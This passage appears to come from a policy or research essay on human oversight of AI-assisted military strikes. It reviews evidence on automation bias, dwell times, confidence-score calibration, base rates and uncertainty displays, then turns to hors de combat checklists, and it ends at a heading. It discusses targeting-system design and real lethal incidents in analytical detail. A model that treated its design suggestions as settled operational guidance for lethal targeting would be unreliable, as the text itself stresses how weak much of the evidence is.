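The usual argument for cognitive forcing starts from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, habitual judgment from slow, deliberate reasoning. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people tend to form a general rule about the machine, such as "it's usually right", and follow it rather than reason about each recommendation separately, unless something makes them think. On this view, an interruption is useful in itself because it gives slower reasoning a chance to start.

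Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, that people weigh the effort of checking the machine's answer against the benefit, and accept the answer when checking does not seem worth it. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI.

In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's route was drawn as a line on the maze than when they saw only its answer, because following a line is much easier than solving the maze. In easy mazes, the line made no difference. Written directions ("left, left, up") did not help even in hard mazes, because following them was tedious. Only 15 people saw a line that changed colour wherever it crossed a wall, but none of them accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers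 when the bonus for each correct maze was raised from 1 cent to 50 cents.

The two accounts differ on why a dwell time might work. If habit is the problem, a pause might help even on a sparse screen. If effort is the problem, a locked button helps mainly because skipping the check no longer saves time. Checking still takes mental effort, and its benefit may be hard to see, because operators seldom learn that they approved a strike on someone who was surrendering. The maze results suggest putting at least as much design work into making mistakes visible as into setting the length of the countdown. They don't rule out habit, though, and both accounts could be partly right.

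### The meal experiment

Most later work on cognitive forcing with AI builds on the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. They analysed the answers of 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave correct advice in 75% of cases. In the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

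Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a note about its uncertainty. Others used one of three forcing designs. In the first, they had to click to see the suggestion. In the second, they made their own choice and could change it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the third, they were told that the AI was processing the image and had to wait 30 seconds for its suggestion. A comparison group had no AI.

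The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove, and how often they followed a wrong suggestion.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right over all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but participants still did much worse on those cases than people who had no AI. Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy across all cases, so the gain on wrong advice must have come with a loss on right advice. Based on a rough calculation from the table, accuracy on right advice fell about five percentage points, from 72% to 67%. In a strike queue, where sound proposals greatly outnumber wrongful ones, a loss of that size could cause many false refusals.

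The result for waiting alone is much less certain. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs and published no separate figures for them. Each design had only about 45 participants, who each saw three wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The wait also came before the advice, so participants looked at the meal with no suggestion to agree with. This is closer to deciding first than to seeing a label while the approval button is locked. The experiment did not test a delay on approval, though people often cite it as a reason to add delays.

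The study also did not test requiring a reason. None of its three designs asked people to consider why the AI might be mistaken, although *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) credits it with showing that doing so makes people rely less on wrong advice.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the systems they trusted and liked least. A commander who chose a confirmation screen based on operators' preferences might well choose the least effective one.

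The experiment also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't. On the full task, forcing raised the first group's success rate when the advice was wrong from 2% to 11%, while the second group's smaller gain was not statistically significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove, the first from 8% to 29% and the second from 9% to 26%. That step is closer to strike confirmation, where the operator has to notice that the machine has misread the picture but doesn't have to work out a better plan. The unequal benefit on the full task may therefore matter less for operators.

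### When the machine itself is slow

In *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020), a master's thesis, participants did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from a faster or slower algorithm. With the slower one, they followed good advice more often and bad advice somewhat less often. This is better than the pattern in the meal experiment, because it suggests that participants got better at telling good advice from bad and not just more cautious. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own reasoning with the algorithm's.

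A delay can also change what people think of a machine, and the direction is hard to predict. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust*, found that people trusted slow algorithms less, because they saw prediction as easy for an algorithm and gave it no credit for taking time. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of chatbots, people who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers as more thoughtful than people who waited 2 seconds did, although the delay did not change how they behaved. An operator who believes the software has spent fifteen seconds studying the target might trust it more for no good reason. It would be safer to show that the countdown is for the operator's own review.

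A delay can also slow the operator down after the wait is over. *Impact of delayed response on Wearable Cognitive Assistance* (2020) found that users of a slow system reacted more slowly to each new instruction and stayed slower for a while after the system sped up. If dwell times have the same effect, a fifteen-second countdown could add more than fifteen seconds to each case, and the operator could still be slower when an urgent case comes up with no countdown.

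### Who judges first in medical imaging

Much like the operator, radiologists look for rare problems in unclear images with a machine's opinion available. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. According to the review, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

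If people are that easily led by a suggestion, it seems sensible to have them judge before they see it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

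The clearest evidence comes from a red triangle that appeared next to a finding when the AI's confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that line should look much alike on the X-ray. The triangle influenced radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start more than those who judged first. The first group reported 48% of the findings just above the line but only 20% of those just below it, compared with 40% and 25% for the second group.

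Deciding first made radiologists agree with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. On findings where experts usually agree, those who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. These differences are small for a sample of 19 people, and overall accuracy was about the same in both groups. The triangles also had little effect on findings that the lead radiologist had classed as critical. That comparison was unplanned, but it suggests that the order may matter less where people already take the decision seriously, as one hopes they do with a strike.

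Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first took no extra time. But the radiologists who judged first changed only about 5% of the answers on which the AI disagreed with them, even though it was more accurate overall. In a strike system, the same reluctance to change an answer would be useful when the machine wrongly labels a man as a combatant, but dangerous when the machine detects a white flag that the operator missed. One remedy is to have the operator reconsider a decision to attack when the machine gives a warning, but not change a judgment of "protected" because the machine recommends an attack.

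Unlike the radiologists, most participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone task gave up their first answers when the robot disagreed. But they were amateurs relying on memory, while the radiologists were experts who could look at the X-ray again. So recording a judgment first is not enough to make people independent. They probably also need the skill to judge the image and continued access to it.

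In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five physicians worked in sequence with a diagnostic AI, apparently starting from their own hypotheses, and six worked side by side with it throughout. Those who worked in sequence agreed with the AI *more*. But all five were specialists, while three of the other six were trainees, so the difference may have had little to do with the order.

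Deciding first has another advantage that doesn't depend on these results. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) points out that if a person agrees with a recommendation that was visible from the start, nobody can tell whether it influenced them. Recording the person's choice before showing the recommendation solves this problem. In a strike system, supervisors could use test targets to compare operators' discrimination before and after they saw the machine's advice. This would show whether the advice helped, and whether some operators were entering the same first judgment every time.

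### Failures outside the original task

The meal experiment used a single low-stakes task, and Buçinca and colleagues call for more research on whether the effect carries over to other settings. They are somewhat confident that it will, because experts making critical decisions also rely on mental shortcuts, but the evidence from elsewhere is less encouraging.

*Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, notes that some researchers have found that forcing can make automation bias worse. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that training people to interrupt their own reasoning reduced errors in a trial on diagnosing bipolar disorder in children but not in one with medical students. Participants in those trials learned a habit of thought and were not locked out of a control, so the results are only loosely relevant to dwell times.

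The evidence reasonably supports the claim that forcing operators to wait or decide first can reduce commission errors in some tasks, but only weakly supports the claim that it will do so in a new task such as strike confirmation.

### The five-second proposal

No published experiment appears to have tested a minimum wait before weapon release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) nevertheless wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The rule would not apply to defence against incoming rockets and shells, where there may be less than a second to respond.

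ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* acknowledges that research on the subject is limited and draws on two areas of research to explain its five-second figure. Studies of drivers taking back control from an automated car suggest that people need at least three seconds to form even a minimal picture of their surroundings and gain little after about seven. Research on telling friend from foe found that delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse. Five seconds falls between the three-second minimum and the ten-second delay.

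Neither line of research supports the number very well. A driver has to work out where the other cars are, which is much easier than deciding whether a man on the ground is wounded or taking aim. The friend-or-foe research measured the harm of old information, which is a good reason to keep the picture current but doesn't show how long an operator should study it. ARI also cites the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The crew had less than ten seconds to act, and ARI concedes that five seconds might not have prevented the shootdown.

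ARI asks for five seconds between the machine's recommendation and the attack, but a system could meet that requirement by letting the operator approve after one second and then holding fire for four more. Even if the law required the approval control to stay locked for the full five seconds, the disputed twenty-second reviews in Gaza would have complied.

ARI reasonably calls the delay one of several preconditions, along with training, a better interface and commanders who expect operators to question the machine. A rule against one-second approvals would at least prevent the worst cases. But five seconds could easily become the normal review time, because a system built to meet the legal minimum gives operators little reason to take longer.

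### What the operator does with the wait

Extra time can improve a decision only if the operator has evidence to examine and examines it. An operator given only a cropped still and a label may finish examining them in three seconds, and another twelve will add nothing. Earlier decisions about sensors and software largely determine what the operator can see. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) makes the related argument that policy on autonomous weapons should define human judgment for the whole engagement and stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. For a dwell time, this means giving the operator recent video, a wider view and a way to request another camera angle before debating how many seconds to require.

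Even with good evidence on the screen, the operator may wait out the delay without examining it. Park's participants used the time to think, but they were volunteers in a short study, and an operator on their two-hundredth case may stop paying attention. The designers can require a task that involves looking, such as marking the person's hands on the video. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a similar check, requiring participants to select the features the AI had highlighted before they could continue. But copying the highlights shows only that the operator read them. Marking the hands before any highlights appear would better test whether the operator had looked at the video.

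Operators may also get used to the delay, as people do with repeated warnings, and learn to press the button the moment it unlocks. Timing records can't show how common this is, because an operator who finished a careful check early will press at the same moment as one who never looked. Test targets can help tell these operators apart. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, which should slow habituation. But it is difficult to pick those cases without relying on the confidence of the same machine the operator is supposed to check.

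Operators and commanders can work around these measures. If the countdown runs whenever a case is open, operators can open ten cases at once and approve them all fifteen seconds later. The software can prevent this by running the countdown only for the case on the screen. It can do less about an operator who always enters "lawful target" as the first judgment to reach the recommendation sooner, or a commander who waives the delay every day. Both habits would show up in records of first judgments and waivers, but someone outside the unit has to read them. Stricter enforcement may lead operators to look for other shortcuts if their workload leaves no time for the wait.

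The most serious objection is that the situation changes during the delay. A man walking covers about seven metres in five seconds, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about seventy. A lawful target may escape, open fire or drive into a crowd. If the operator is looking at a still image, waiting makes the decision worse because the evidence gets older. Live video lets the operator see what changes during the wait, such as a person dropping a weapon. A dwell time therefore makes sense only if the picture keeps updating and the operator can refuse the strike at any point during the wait. The system should also withdraw the proposal if the target disappears from view.

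## Showing the operator how uncertain the machine is

An operator with a live picture and fifteen seconds to study it still has to decide how much to trust the machine's label. Many systems show a confidence score beside the label in the hope that operators will check harder when the score is low, but this works only if the score means what the operator thinks it means.

### What a confidence score is

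An image classifier gives an image a score for each category it has learned. The score is higher the more the image resembles that category's training examples. The software converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, usually with a formula called softmax, which raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a detection scores 3 for "armed combatant", 1 for "unarmed person" and 0 for "animal". The shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the operator sees "armed combatant, 84%".

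The formula does not guarantee that an 84% share for "armed combatant" means an 84% chance that the person is one. The shares add up to 100% whatever is in the picture. If the picture shows a scarecrow holding a stick, the formula still divides the 100% among the same three categories, and perhaps gives most of it to "armed combatant".

Calibration is the match between a stated confidence and how often the machine is right at that confidence. Say testers check 200 detections against known answers. The machine scored 100 of them at 90% and got 78 right, and scored the other 100 at 60% and got 56 right. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each by its share of the cases:

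(100/200) × |0.90 − 0.78| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.56| = 0.08

The gap is larger than average at high scores, where an operator is most likely to rely on the score. Such overconfidence is common, and *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) describes neural networks and large language models as particularly prone to it. Developers can often shrink the gap by dividing the raw numbers by a constant before applying the formula (dividing by 2 in the example above turns 84% into 63%). But they choose the constant using cases whose answers they know, so the correction fits the conditions of those cases and may fail in others.

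A well-calibrated score can also be useless. If 80% of the people in an area are combatants, a system that labels every person there "combatant, 80%" is perfectly calibrated but does not help the operator tell combatants from non-combatants.

### What the score leaves out

Some doubt comes from a poor image. Fog, distance or a bad angle can make a rifle look like a shovel, and a second camera or a few more seconds of video may show which it is.

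Other doubt comes from an unfamiliar situation, such as a militia in clothing that wasn't in the classifier's training data, or farmers carrying long tools on their shoulders. The confidence score can stay high in these cases because the classifier still has to divide 100% among the categories it was trained on. Zooming in doesn't help much. The operator needs advice from someone who knows the area, or a separate warning that the scene is unlike the training data.

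A confidence score covers only the distinction that the developers trained the classifier to make. If they trained it to separate armed people from unarmed ones, a score of 97% for "armed combatant" does not show whether the man is surrendering. Better calibration would not help, because it only makes the score match how often the label is right. A man who holds his rifle over his head to give it up might even get a higher score, because the rifle is in full view.

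A percentage alone merges the first two kinds of doubt and omits the last. The screen should at least show what the score measures, for example "Armed: 97%. Surrender or injury: not assessed."

### The same score in a different place

A score can become wrong when the unit moves, even for what it does measure. An example is a detector that catches 90% of combatants, wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, and is used on 1,000 people in three places.

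| Combatants among those observed | Combatants flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 20 | 97% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |

The detector performs identically in all three locations, but the base rate, the share of combatants among the people it observes, differs. If developers calibrated the display at the first location, it will still show 97% at the second, where nearly a third of the flags are wrong.

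The correction is easy if somebody knows the new base rate. At the first location, the odds that a flag is right are 720 to 20, or 36 to 1. The odds that any given person is a combatant are 4 to 1 at the first location and 1 to 4 at the second, a drop by a factor of 16. Dividing 36 by 16 gives odds of 2.25 to 1 that a flag at the second location is right, or a probability of 69%.

Hospitals can adjust an AI's scores for how common a disease is because they have records of their patients. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) did this for three diseases, so that a score of 50 meant the same thing for each. Nobody has a reliable count of the combatants in a contested town, and their share of the people there can change within hours as civilians flee or fighters leave. The detector's error rates probably change too,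 which the table does not account for.

Officers could tell operators what share to expect, but this carries a risk. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian defence research project, describes an experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to engage. When the instructions mentioned a general threat, the reservists misidentified friends and neutrals as hostile slightly more often and were no better at spotting real enemies. An inflated estimate of the base rate could also lead operators to mistake more friends and neutrals for enemies.

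### Numbers, words, colours and blur

Designers can show the machine's uncertainty as a word, a percentage or a count. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people find words more natural, while numbers are more precise and less ambiguous. "Probable" may mean 60% to one operator and 90% to another, which is a serious drawback when someone's life depends on the answer. A count such as "wrong in 3 of 10 similar cases" may be better than either a word or a percentage. Gardony and colleagues report that frequencies communicate uncertainty more effectively than percentages, especially to people who are less comfortable with numbers. A count also invites the operator to ask which ten cases it is based on, which matters when the machine is moved to a new place, because those cases may not resemble the ones there.

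A colour band is faster to read, but it exaggerates small differences near the cutoff. If green starts at 90%, detections at 89% and 91% look quite different even though they are almost identical. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment reacted to a cutoff like this. Green also suggests permission to fire, although it indicates only confidence in the label.

A blurred or ringed symbol shows the doubt where the operator is already looking. But a map symbol also marks a position, so a fuzzy edge meant to show doubt about who somebody is could look like doubt about where he is. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which its designers struggled to blur the range of a forecast without seeming to change the range's shape or position. It also cites earlier work on decisions about shutting off power lines, in which different displays had similar effects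 on professional grid operators and laypeople, but the professionals tolerated much less risk. If that holds for strikes, experiments on volunteers may be a fair guide to which format works better, but not to how often trained operators will approve a strike.

Ranked alternatives, such as "armed combatant 55%, person with tool 40%", at least show the operator a competing explanation. Conformal prediction, a more formal version, lists enough labels to include the right one at a chosen average rate, such as 95%. It gives a clear image one label and an ambiguous image several. The rate is guaranteed only if new cases resemble those the developers used to set up the method, so moving to a new area also undermines the guarantee. The list can never include "surrendering" if the classifier did not learn that category. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), it is still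 unclear how such lists affect people's decisions compared with other displays.

### Telling soldiers how reliable the aid is

Armies faced a simple version of this problem before they had image classifiers. In one kind of combat-identification system, a device on the rifle sends a laser query and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet responds. A response is good evidence that the target is a friend, but no response could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

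Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 participants decide whom to shoot in a simulation, with and without such an aid. They varied the aid's reliability and told only half of the participants what it was. They measured reliance by the decision threshold, which is how much visual evidence a participant needed before firing. A soldier should need less evidence if four in five of the targets that get no response from the aid are enemies than if only two in three are. The researchers could calculate the ideal threshold from the share of enemies and the points they assigned to hits and mistakes, and compare each participant's threshold with it.

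According to Bryant's summary, participants were bad at estimating the aid's reliability, and those who were told the true figure trusted and used the aid more appropriately. That is decent evidence for disclosure, but the improvement was in participants' decision threshold, and which threshold counted as "appropriate" depended on the points the researchers assigned. No army has an agreed way to weigh killing a man who is surrendering against sparing one who is not. An overall reliability figure also doesn't help anyone tell when a lack of response comes from a friend with a dead battery.

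Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then compared displays that showed reliability as a proportion with displays that used a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell. They also varied whether reliability was combined with the identification or shown separately. Participants discriminated better with the fading graphic, and relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the two kinds of information. This is plausibly because they couldn't read the identification on a combined display without also seeing its reliability. The result is a reason to show doubt inside the label on a strike screen, where a hurried operator can't miss it, rather than in a corner. The study is the best available evidence for a particular layout, but participants only had to separate friends from enemies, and the task did not include anyone surrendering.

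Explaining why an aid might err can lead people to rely on it too much. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked university students to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs of military terrain with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids. Telling them why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when that reliance was unwarranted. A note such as "less accurate in fog" could therefore make an operator trust the machine too much on a clear day.

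Studies in this literature seldom test real soldiers. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a 2003 thesis, tested twelve American military police soldiers in live-fire scenarios. They wore goggles that dimmed their view and used an identification aid that was 100% or 60% reliable. Their vision and the aid's reliability both affected the outcome, but the thesis did not compare ways of displaying that reliability.

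### Confidence that changes from case to case

The strongest result in favour of showing confidence comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a motion simulator while a neural network helped them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability. The other half also saw a continually updated display of the system's confidence, and they stalled significantly less often. They also estimated the system's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

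The pilots were experienced professionals under a realistic workload, which makes the study unusually relevant. But the last of those advantages depends on being able to correct a mistake. The aircraft keeps responding, so a pilot who has chosen the wrong remedy finds out and can switch to the other. A strike operator may be able to abort before impact, but can't reverse the strike afterwards.

In a target-detection experiment, Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each (*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, 2009). After each image, an aid showed how confident it was that an enemy target was present, as a number on a coloured bar. The scores were accurate, with targets appearing in 75% of the images scored 75%, and likewise for 50% and 25%.

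Without the aid, students reported a target in 57% of the poor images that had none. A score of 25% lowered this to 41%, and a score of 75% raised it to 81%. For clear images, the figures were 36%, 26% and 63%. Following an accurate score makes sense on average, since a target probably is there when the score is 75%. But a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that, in poor images with that score, students reported a target in only about 79% of those that did contain one. They could not tell the two kinds of image apart and were probably going by the score. If strike operators did the same, confirmation would give almost no protection to people whom the machine had wrongly given high scores.

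The description of the aid also affected students' judgments, much as the West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as well tested. When the images were poor and the aid showed 50% confidence, students who believed they had an advanced "expert" system reported nonexistent targets 68% of the time, compared with 58% for those who believed theirs was obsolete.

Studies of newer AI systems have mostly found the same thing. In a loan-approval task, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that people relied more on the AI when it displayed high confidence, and reported less mental effort. This is the intended effect if the score is right, but a wrong score would discourage checking in the same way. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested uncertainty marks at several levels of detail in text from a language model.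 Marks on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more without making them better at catching its errors. Marks on the relations within an answer made people click fewer links and run fewer searches, apparently because they used the marks in place of checking. However, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that confidence barely predicted whether people switched their answers.

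A low score also helps only if the person can do better than the machine on that case. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence information did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. When conditions such as fog make a case hard for both the classifier and the operator, a low score should bring in another sensor or stop the strike, because asking the same person to look harder at the same image is unlikely to help much.

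### When the machine answers "cannot tell"

The bluntest way to show doubt is to withhold the machine's recommendation. This should protect operators from its worst guesses, provided they then judge the case as they would without it. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether people do this in an online survey of 259 clinicians. The clinicians chose treatments for written cases based on the records of real hospital patients who had trouble breathing because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician first worked without AI. Then one group saw all of the AI's scores, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of any wrong scores.

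The results below are for the conditions on which the software would have withheld its score.

| | No AI | All scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments chosen | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores eliminated the unneeded treatments that the AI had caused, but not the missed treatments. Clinicians seem to have taken a withheld score as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though each had ticked a box confirming that the message did not indicate this either way. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the diseases with visible scores came to mind more easily.

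A strike screen could easily have the same effect. If it shows "armed: 94%, wounded: cannot tell, surrendering: cannot tell", an operator may notice the first item, read the other two as "no sign of it", and miss a surrender as the clinicians missed treatments. Clinicians who had used such tools at work showed little of the effect, which gives some hope for training, but they differed from the rest in other ways and the comparison was exploratory. The test also favored the design because the researchers knew the right answers and had the software withhold every wrong score, which no fielded system could do.

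Withholding some advice can change how people treat the rest. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that always advised with one that sometimes abstained, using a series of personal-finance decisions. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received from the selective AI, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own views. People who rated their own expertise low tended to accept less. The advice was always sound, so the experts benefited from accepting more of it. Experienced strike operators might similarly become more open to *wrong* recommendations if they assume that a machine that abstains when uncertain must be right when it does answer.

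The operator also needs a "cannot tell" button, but seeing the machine's answer may discourage them from using it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. In its third study, with 863 participants, access to AI advice lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points without stakes and by about 11 with them. Letting the operator record "cannot tell" before the recommendation appears should help, provided the system treats that answer as a refusal until better evidence arrives.

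### Learning to discount a bad score

Operators might learn to correct for a badly calibrated score. Li and Steyvers tested this with 200 people, who judged whether an AI had correctly said which colour of dots was more numerous. The numbers of dots were equal, so participants could rely only on the AI's confidence score. With an overconfident AI, they went from 55% correct in the first ten of fifty rounds to 87% in the last ten. When high scores meant that the AI was probably wrong, participants improved from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them never really learned this.

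They found out after every round whether they had been right, which strike operators almost never do. Test targets could supply some of that feedback, but in a slow queue an operator would need dozens of shifts to see fifty of them. By then, a software update or a move to another sector might well have changed what the scores meant.

Systems such as Maven now include a language model, and confidence scores from language models need particular suspicion. A model that writes a summary of a target can also write "confidence: 95%", and that figure may not be based on any measured error rate. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to give a number, and in 14% when it answered in words. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) states a related finding in its title.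 On a screen, such a number looks the same as a tested one unless the designers label its origin.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found that time pressure increased their reliance on the AI and seemed to worsen the damage from its errors. An operator with ten seconds to decide may read the label and ignore even a good score, which is another reason to state the uncertainty in the label.

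### When a threshold becomes an approval

A commander can also turn a score into a rule by telling operators to approve anything above 90% unless they see a clear reason not to. This treats a statistic about a label as permission to attack and leaves the operator with little to decide. The rule is appealing because it is consistent and fast, and because operators can cite it if someone later questions an approval.

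Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated and the proposals above the line average 95%. Among 500 proposals, about 25 people will have the wrong label, not counting correctly labelled fighters who have since surrendered or collapsed. If the unit moves from the first place in the base-rate table to the second, flags that still show 97% will clear the line, but only 69% of them will be right. A commander who wants more targets can also lower the line to 80% without changing anything on the operator's screen. In Kahn and colleagues' reading of Lavender, a choice of this kind mattered more than the seconds each officer spent on a target.

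A threshold is easier to defend if it can only stop strikes. The system would withhold any proposal that scored below the threshold, and the operator would still have to judge the person in the picture in every remaining case, including everything the score does not cover. Someone outside the unit should also have a record of who set the threshold, and of where and when the developers tested the scores it uses.

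## Checklists for surrender, capture and incapacity

Like a confidence score, a "confirm target" button does not address whether a man is hors de combat. An operator can correctly confirm that he has a rifle and the right uniform without considering this. A general reminder to be careful may not solve the problem. In flight-simulator experiments, prompting crews to verify the automation's output did not stop them from making errors.

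A checklist replaces the single confirmation with specific questions, such as whether the person is surrendering or is too badly hurt to fight. The approval control stays locked until the operator has answered them all. The checklist mainly helps with omission errors, because it prompts the operator to look for things the machine did not flag.

### Few proposals exist

No published Red Cross, UN, academic or military document appears to set out a hors de combat checklist for the person confirming a strike. The closest military equivalent is probably the card of engagement rules that soldiers carry. The 2003 card for American-led land forces in Iraq prohibited engaging anyone who had surrendered or was out of the battle because of sickness or wounds. The rule was clear, but soldiers had to remember it at the right moment.

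*Decision-Making Process in Military Combat Operations* (2013), a guide for military staffs from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats captured and wounded people mostly as a planning problem. Under the guide, staffs should estimate how many there will be and assign units to search, guard and evacuate them. For artillery and air strikes, staffs should verify the nature and use of each target and weigh the expected collateral damage, but that part of the guide includes no question about whether a fighter has surrendered.

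Academic work has concentrated on rules for the machine. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers turn the law of targeting into formal tests that software could run, covering distinction, proportionality and the reduction of civilian harm. They want the tests repeated up to the "execution moment", after which nobody can undo the attack. A hors de combat check would need the same repetition. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) lists rules for an autonomous weapon, including one under which the weapon keeps tracking a target who complies with a demand to surrender but does not attack. Tracking without attacking is sensible in doubtful cases too, but the rule doesn't cover an unconscious person, who can't comply with a demand.

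The UN talks on autonomous weapons have not filled the gap. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "understandable human-machine interfaces" and for measures to "prevent and mitigate" automation bias, but it never mentions people hors de combat. It also drops the May 2025 wording about *detecting* the bias. Because it defines these weapons as ones that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, the draft may not cover a system that needs approval for every attack. The final report, which the experts adopted in September 2026, may differ from the draft.

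In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of unlawful harm, including to wounded, sick or surrendering fighters. A ban would protect someone surrendering to such a weapon better than any checklist, but it would not necessarily cover systems in which a human approves each strike.

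Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person selected, so a commander can't fully meet it when switching the weapon on. This is a legal reason to ask about each person separately. Sari divides the duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and establishing which individual is under attack. A checklist would help mostly with legal status and would do little for an operator whose information is wrong.

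### Why surrender is hard to recognise

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow examines whether autonomous weapons could recognise surrender. He argues that telling that an enemy soldier has dropped his weapon, left cover and raised his hands is much harder than finding him in a picture. The signals also vary between countries and between types of unit, so recognising surrender ultimately means recognising an intention. The person must intend to stop fighting, to signal this, and to make the signal so plain that missing it would be unreasonable.

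Some surrender signals are false, and a weapon that accepted every one would be easy to fool. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is perfidy, a war crime. Sparrow points out that an attacker may sometimes lawfully fire on people who appear to be surrendering if it is reasonable to conclude that they are faking. But fighters who merely stop shooting when a drone arrives have neither surrendered nor committed perfidy, so the operator can infer very little from the fact that they have stopped.

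Sparrow considers making the weapon ask a human for permission to attack. He objects that this works only if the weapon asks before *every* attack, since otherwise it may fail to notice a surrender and never ask. He also objects that asking gives up much of the speed and independence that make autonomous weapons attractive. Strike confirmation meets the first objection and accepts the loss of speed and independence. But Sparrow's case for humans rests on their skill at reading other people's intentions, and an operator watching a small thermal image has much less evidence of those intentions than a soldier standing ten metres away.

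Lawyers also disagree about whether anyone can surrender to an aircraft. In February 2007, according to a US military log that WikiLeaks later published, an Apache helicopter crew in Iraq reported that two men wanted to surrender. A military lawyer replied that they could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, and the crew killed them. The Pentagon's law of war manual requires that it be feasible for the other side to accept a surrender. The text of Article 41 contains no such condition. If an American version of the checklist asked whether anyone could accept the surrender, the answer for a lone drone would usually be no, and most people who tried to surrender to it could lose their protection.

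### An illustrative checklist

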